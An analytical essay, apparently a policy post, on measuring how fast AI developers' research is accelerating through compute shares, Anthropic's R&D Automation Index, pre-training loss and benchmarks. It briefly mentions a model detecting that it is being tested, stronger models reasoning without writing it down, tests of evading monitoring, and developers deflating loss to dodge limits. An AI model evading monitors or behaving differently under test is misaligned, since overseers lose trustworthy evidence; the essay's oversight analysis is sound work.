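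A better model can also speed up research suddenly with no change in compute allocation. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives an example from mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved problems for more than a year when it upgraded to one particular model and groundbreaking results began to arrive one after another. Pachocki thinks pre-training research could see a similar rush of discoveries as soon as 2027. If the new model ran on the same chips as the old one, an overseer would see nothing unusual in the compute report.

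Compute shares are most useful for detecting large, deliberate shifts in how a developer uses its compute, such as a decision to move chips from serving customers to running research agents. They are much less useful for detecting when agents have simply become better at research.

### Rises in internal inference without acceleration

Internal inference can also rise for reasons unrelated to faster research. The table shows a developer with 100 units of compute before and after three different changes.

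| | Before | Cheaper models | Fewer customers | More automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal inference | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
| External inference | 40 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Experiments and training | 50 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Idle | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Internal ÷ external | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Compute per token (index) | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Customers' tokens (index) | 100 | 100 | 75 | 100 |

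The ratio of internal to external inference can rise without research getting faster. A developer's models might become efficient enough to serve the same customer demand with half the chips, while its staff use three times as many tokens, mostly to summarise meetings and write routine documents. Or customer demand might fall, and the developer, unable to cancel its chip leases, might let staff use the spare chips for low-priority jobs. In both cases, the ratio rises about as much as it would if agents took over research.

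The last two rows help distinguish these cases. Compute per token halves only when the models become more efficient, and customers use fewer tokens only when demand falls. Weak demand is an unlikely explanation at Anthropic, which has more customers than it can serve, but that could change after its new capacity arrives.

Agents can also work on genuine research problems and achieve very little. The Decoder describes a test in which METR asked six AI models to speed up an already well-optimised version of the NanoGPT training method, with up to $10,000 each for compute and running costs. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. METR's very uncertain estimate for human contributors is $2,500 for each 1%, so people could have made the same gains for about $2,500 and $3,750. More recent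 models would probably do better. An overseer who saw only the compute used in this test would have counted all six attempts as automated research.

### Whether compute limits research

The effect of more research agents depends partly on whether they have enough compute for experiments. If every new idea needs a large experiment, agents that suggest ten times as many ideas will mostly lengthen the queue for experiments. In the table's last column, the developer took 20 units from experiments and training to run more agents. If experiments were already the main limit on its research, that change would slow the research, and a rising internal share would indicate a slowdown.

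People can be the limit too. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic found that human code review had become its constraint as Claude wrote more of the code. The company called this an example of Amdahl's law, which relates the speed of a whole process to the speed of one part:

Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ k)

Here s is the share of the total time that the part used to take, and k is how many times faster that part has become. If writing code took 60% of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole job becomes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time, the job would be only 2.5 times as fast.

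Chan and colleagues think at least some acceleration is plausible, but expect it to be dampened by compute shortages and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work. METR found no convincing evidence that Anthropic would reach such a limit within a year, and attributed most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI. OpenAI also reported much faster progress in pre-training in 2026, but attributes this mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only a smaller part to automation, although AI made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models. Both accounts could be right, because METR's estimate covers progress on benchmarks and OpenAI's covers pre-training.

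The answer also affects how much a limit on compute would slow a developer. ChinaTalk argues that American companies could give up a large share of their compute and fall behind less than people expect, because each step in capability needs several times as much compute as the last. In the example where effective compute grows ninefold a year, losing half the chips would put a developer only 3.8 months behind. But this assumes that efficiency still triples every year. If researchers with fewer chips could only double it, the developer would be six months behind after a year, and further behind each year after that.

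Public evidence doesn't show which assumption is closer to the truth. An overseer therefore can't convert a change in compute shares into a change in the speed of research, and needs measures of the research and its results.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its research is done by AI. The index uses Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic describes this as AI "leading" the work.

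Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas that Anthropic measured had reached AL5. Anthropic calls the index behind these figures a prototype. It built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic's own models rated the work.

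The index comes much closer than a compute share to measuring what an overseer wants to know. It would not rise just because staff used spare chips to summarise meetings, unless the raters mistook the summaries for research. It could also detect agents taking over more research without using more chips.

But the index could double with little change in the pace of research. More than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above and 26% is at AL4, so at least 64% is at AL3, and a lot of that could move to AL4 if staff began giving their agents slightly briefer instructions. Agents that lead a quarter of the work may also produce less than a quarter of the progress, if they lead many small tasks and few important ones.

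According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. A model might overrate the contribution of models like itself. Changing the rater could also change the index even if the work stayed the same. Anthropic could check for these problems by having each new rater rescore an old month's records and by asking people outside the company to score a random sample. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Anthropic believes other developers could calculate the index from their own data and have third parties validate it.

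### Pre-training loss

Loss is another way of expressing perplexity. When a model processes text it has not seen, it gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next probabilities of p₁, p₂ and so on, for N tokens:

Loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and it usually falls if a developer uses more physical compute for pre-training or improves its methods. It could therefore distinguish developer A from developer B even though their compute figures are the same.

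OpenAI measures its models' loss on a fixed snapshot of its own code, kept out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 0.732 for a model still unreleased in November 2026. On average, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and the unreleased model about 48%.

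OpenAI argues that new and often unpredicted abilities have emerged as loss has fallen, and that loss remains informative when models have outgrown existing benchmarks. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss between about 0.68 and 0.70. He wants developers to agree on limits based on loss and other measures, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

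Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own losses. He calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. Loss also summarises broad abilities in a single number, and developers can measure it before they begin reinforcement learning, which may carry its own risks. But he sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

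Most important for an overseer, loss does not include the gains from reinforcement learning. The table gives some of the figures that 机器之心 reported. The benchmark score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so only losses from the same company can be compared.

| Model | Loss | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
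| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was much more capable.

Kaplan also warns that developers could easily make their loss look worse to stay within a limit, by changing how training slows down at the end or by training the model on goals besides predicting the next token. This would do a developer almost no commercial harm, because customers don't buy a model for its loss. Making a model look worse on a broad set of benchmarks would mean selling a worse product or lying, which an auditor is more likely to catch.

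Kaplan's remaining objection is that developers might respond to a limit by using smaller pre-trained models and much more reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. In Anthropic's automated tests, misbehaviour scores (lower is better) fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest of four recent models. Kaplan treats this evidence as preliminary because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested. He accepts that stronger pre-trained models are harder to monitor because they can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

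Two of these objections apply mainly to limits, because a developer that only publishes its loss has little reason to make it look worse or to change how it trains. The problem with reinforcement learning remains. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. An overseer who relied on loss would have missed nearly all of the progress from reasoning models.

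Measuring progress by loss can also exaggerate an acceleration. According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about 4 to 10 times as fast since early 2026 as before, but that improvement in benchmark scores had sped up much less.

The same drop in loss also does not always mean the same improvement. No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss. The fall from 0.761 to 0.732 on OpenAI's code removed 11% of the avoidable loss if the minimum is 0.50, but 26% if it is 0.65.

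Comparing companies is harder still, because each divides text into tokens in its own way. thezvi quotes Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, who suggests reporting bits per byte:

Bits per byte = loss × number of tokens ÷ (number of bytes × ln 2)

Suppose one model divides 1,000 bytes of code into 300 tokens and has a loss of 0.80 nats per token, and another divides it into 250 tokens and has a loss of 0.96. The second model's loss is 20% higher per token, but both losses come to about 0.35 bits per byte. The companies would also need to test their models on the same text and be sure that none of the models had been trained on it.

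### What the loss curves reveal to competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave their competitors some useful information. OpenAI's curve shows that the company got little from pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and a great deal from it in 2026, which a rival would want to know when deciding how to divide its chips between pre-training and reinforcement learning. The figure for the unreleased model shows that OpenAI had finished, or nearly finished, pre-training a model better than its best product.

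A rival can also guess which models share pre-training. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, as do Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so in each case the later model probably scores higher because of post-training. This information is less sensitive for models that are years old.

Anthropic's curve contains more recent details, including three internal models dated August, September and November 2026, with losses of 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225. METR had already published approximate end dates for three of the company's training runs that year. If these are the same models, a rival now has a date, a loss and a benchmark score for each run.

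Loss alone does not show how much physical compute a developer used. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's code, with OpenAI's permission, and got a loss of 0.819. Suppose doubling compute lowers the loss of Microsoft's models by 0.02. Microsoft would then need about 7.5 times as much compute to match GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761. But it could not tell from the losses how much of OpenAI's lead came from more chips and how much from better methods.

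To estimate how efficient Anthropic's methods are, a rival would also need to know how much compute Anthropic used. McCandlish partly revealed this when he said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. If a competitor needed 5 × 10^26 FLOP to reach the same benchmark score as one of those models, it would know that Anthropic's methods were at least five times as efficient as its own. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that McCandlish accepted that the disclosure puts Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage but thought the issue too important to keep the figure secret.

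A developer that publishes its loss should therefore be careful about also publishing an index of pre-training compute. An auditor could instead receive both and report only whether efficiency had grown faster than before.

### A combined set of measures

Benchmark scores would cover the gains that loss misses, but they also measure speed imperfectly. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that scores like the Epoch Capabilities Index have no natural unit. Going from 115 to 130 on an IQ test is not clearly the same improvement as going from 85 to 100, and an apparent acceleration may partly reflect how the scale was built. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures, beginning around the time reasoning models appeared, but none on a fourth. The fourth test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers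 have not recently trained their models for those conditions.

This is one reason to combine metrics, as Chan and colleagues recommend. Five additions to a report of compute shares would correct most of the errors described above.

| Addition | Error it corrects |
|---|---|
| Index of total compute | Missed signal: a developer uses much more compute for everything, but its shares stay the same |
| Indices of compute per token and customers' tokens | False alarm: cheaper models or weak demand raise the ratio of internal to external inference |
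| Pre-training loss on a fixed text | Missed signal: better methods speed up progress with the same compute |
| Benchmark scores for the best internal model | Missed signal: reinforcement learning improves models without lowering their loss |
| R&D Automation Index, with outside checks | False alarm: internal inference rises because of routine work. Missed signal: better agents do more research on the same chips |

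Developers A and B would have the same shares and total compute, but B's loss would fall faster and its benchmark scores would probably rise faster. The R&D Automation Index would then help an overseer judge whether agents were the reason. If internal inference rose while the other measures continued as before, the overseer could ask for an explanation before treating the rise as an emergency.

Most of these additions would reveal little about the next training run. The exceptions are the loss and benchmark scores of unreleased models. An auditor could receive these figures as soon as they exist, and the public could see them when the models are released. The delay would matter less if the auditor could tell the public immediately that progress had sped up.

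Kaplan proposes a similar combination, according to 机器之心. He would keep loss as an early warning and add benchmark scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research and how much people remain involved. Embedded evaluators would run their own tests on the strongest internal models. He also supports a waiting period of some days before a company uses a new model for capabilities research. Unlike regular reports, this would give evaluators time to test a model like the one that transformed OpenAI's work in mathematics before it could do the same for AI research.
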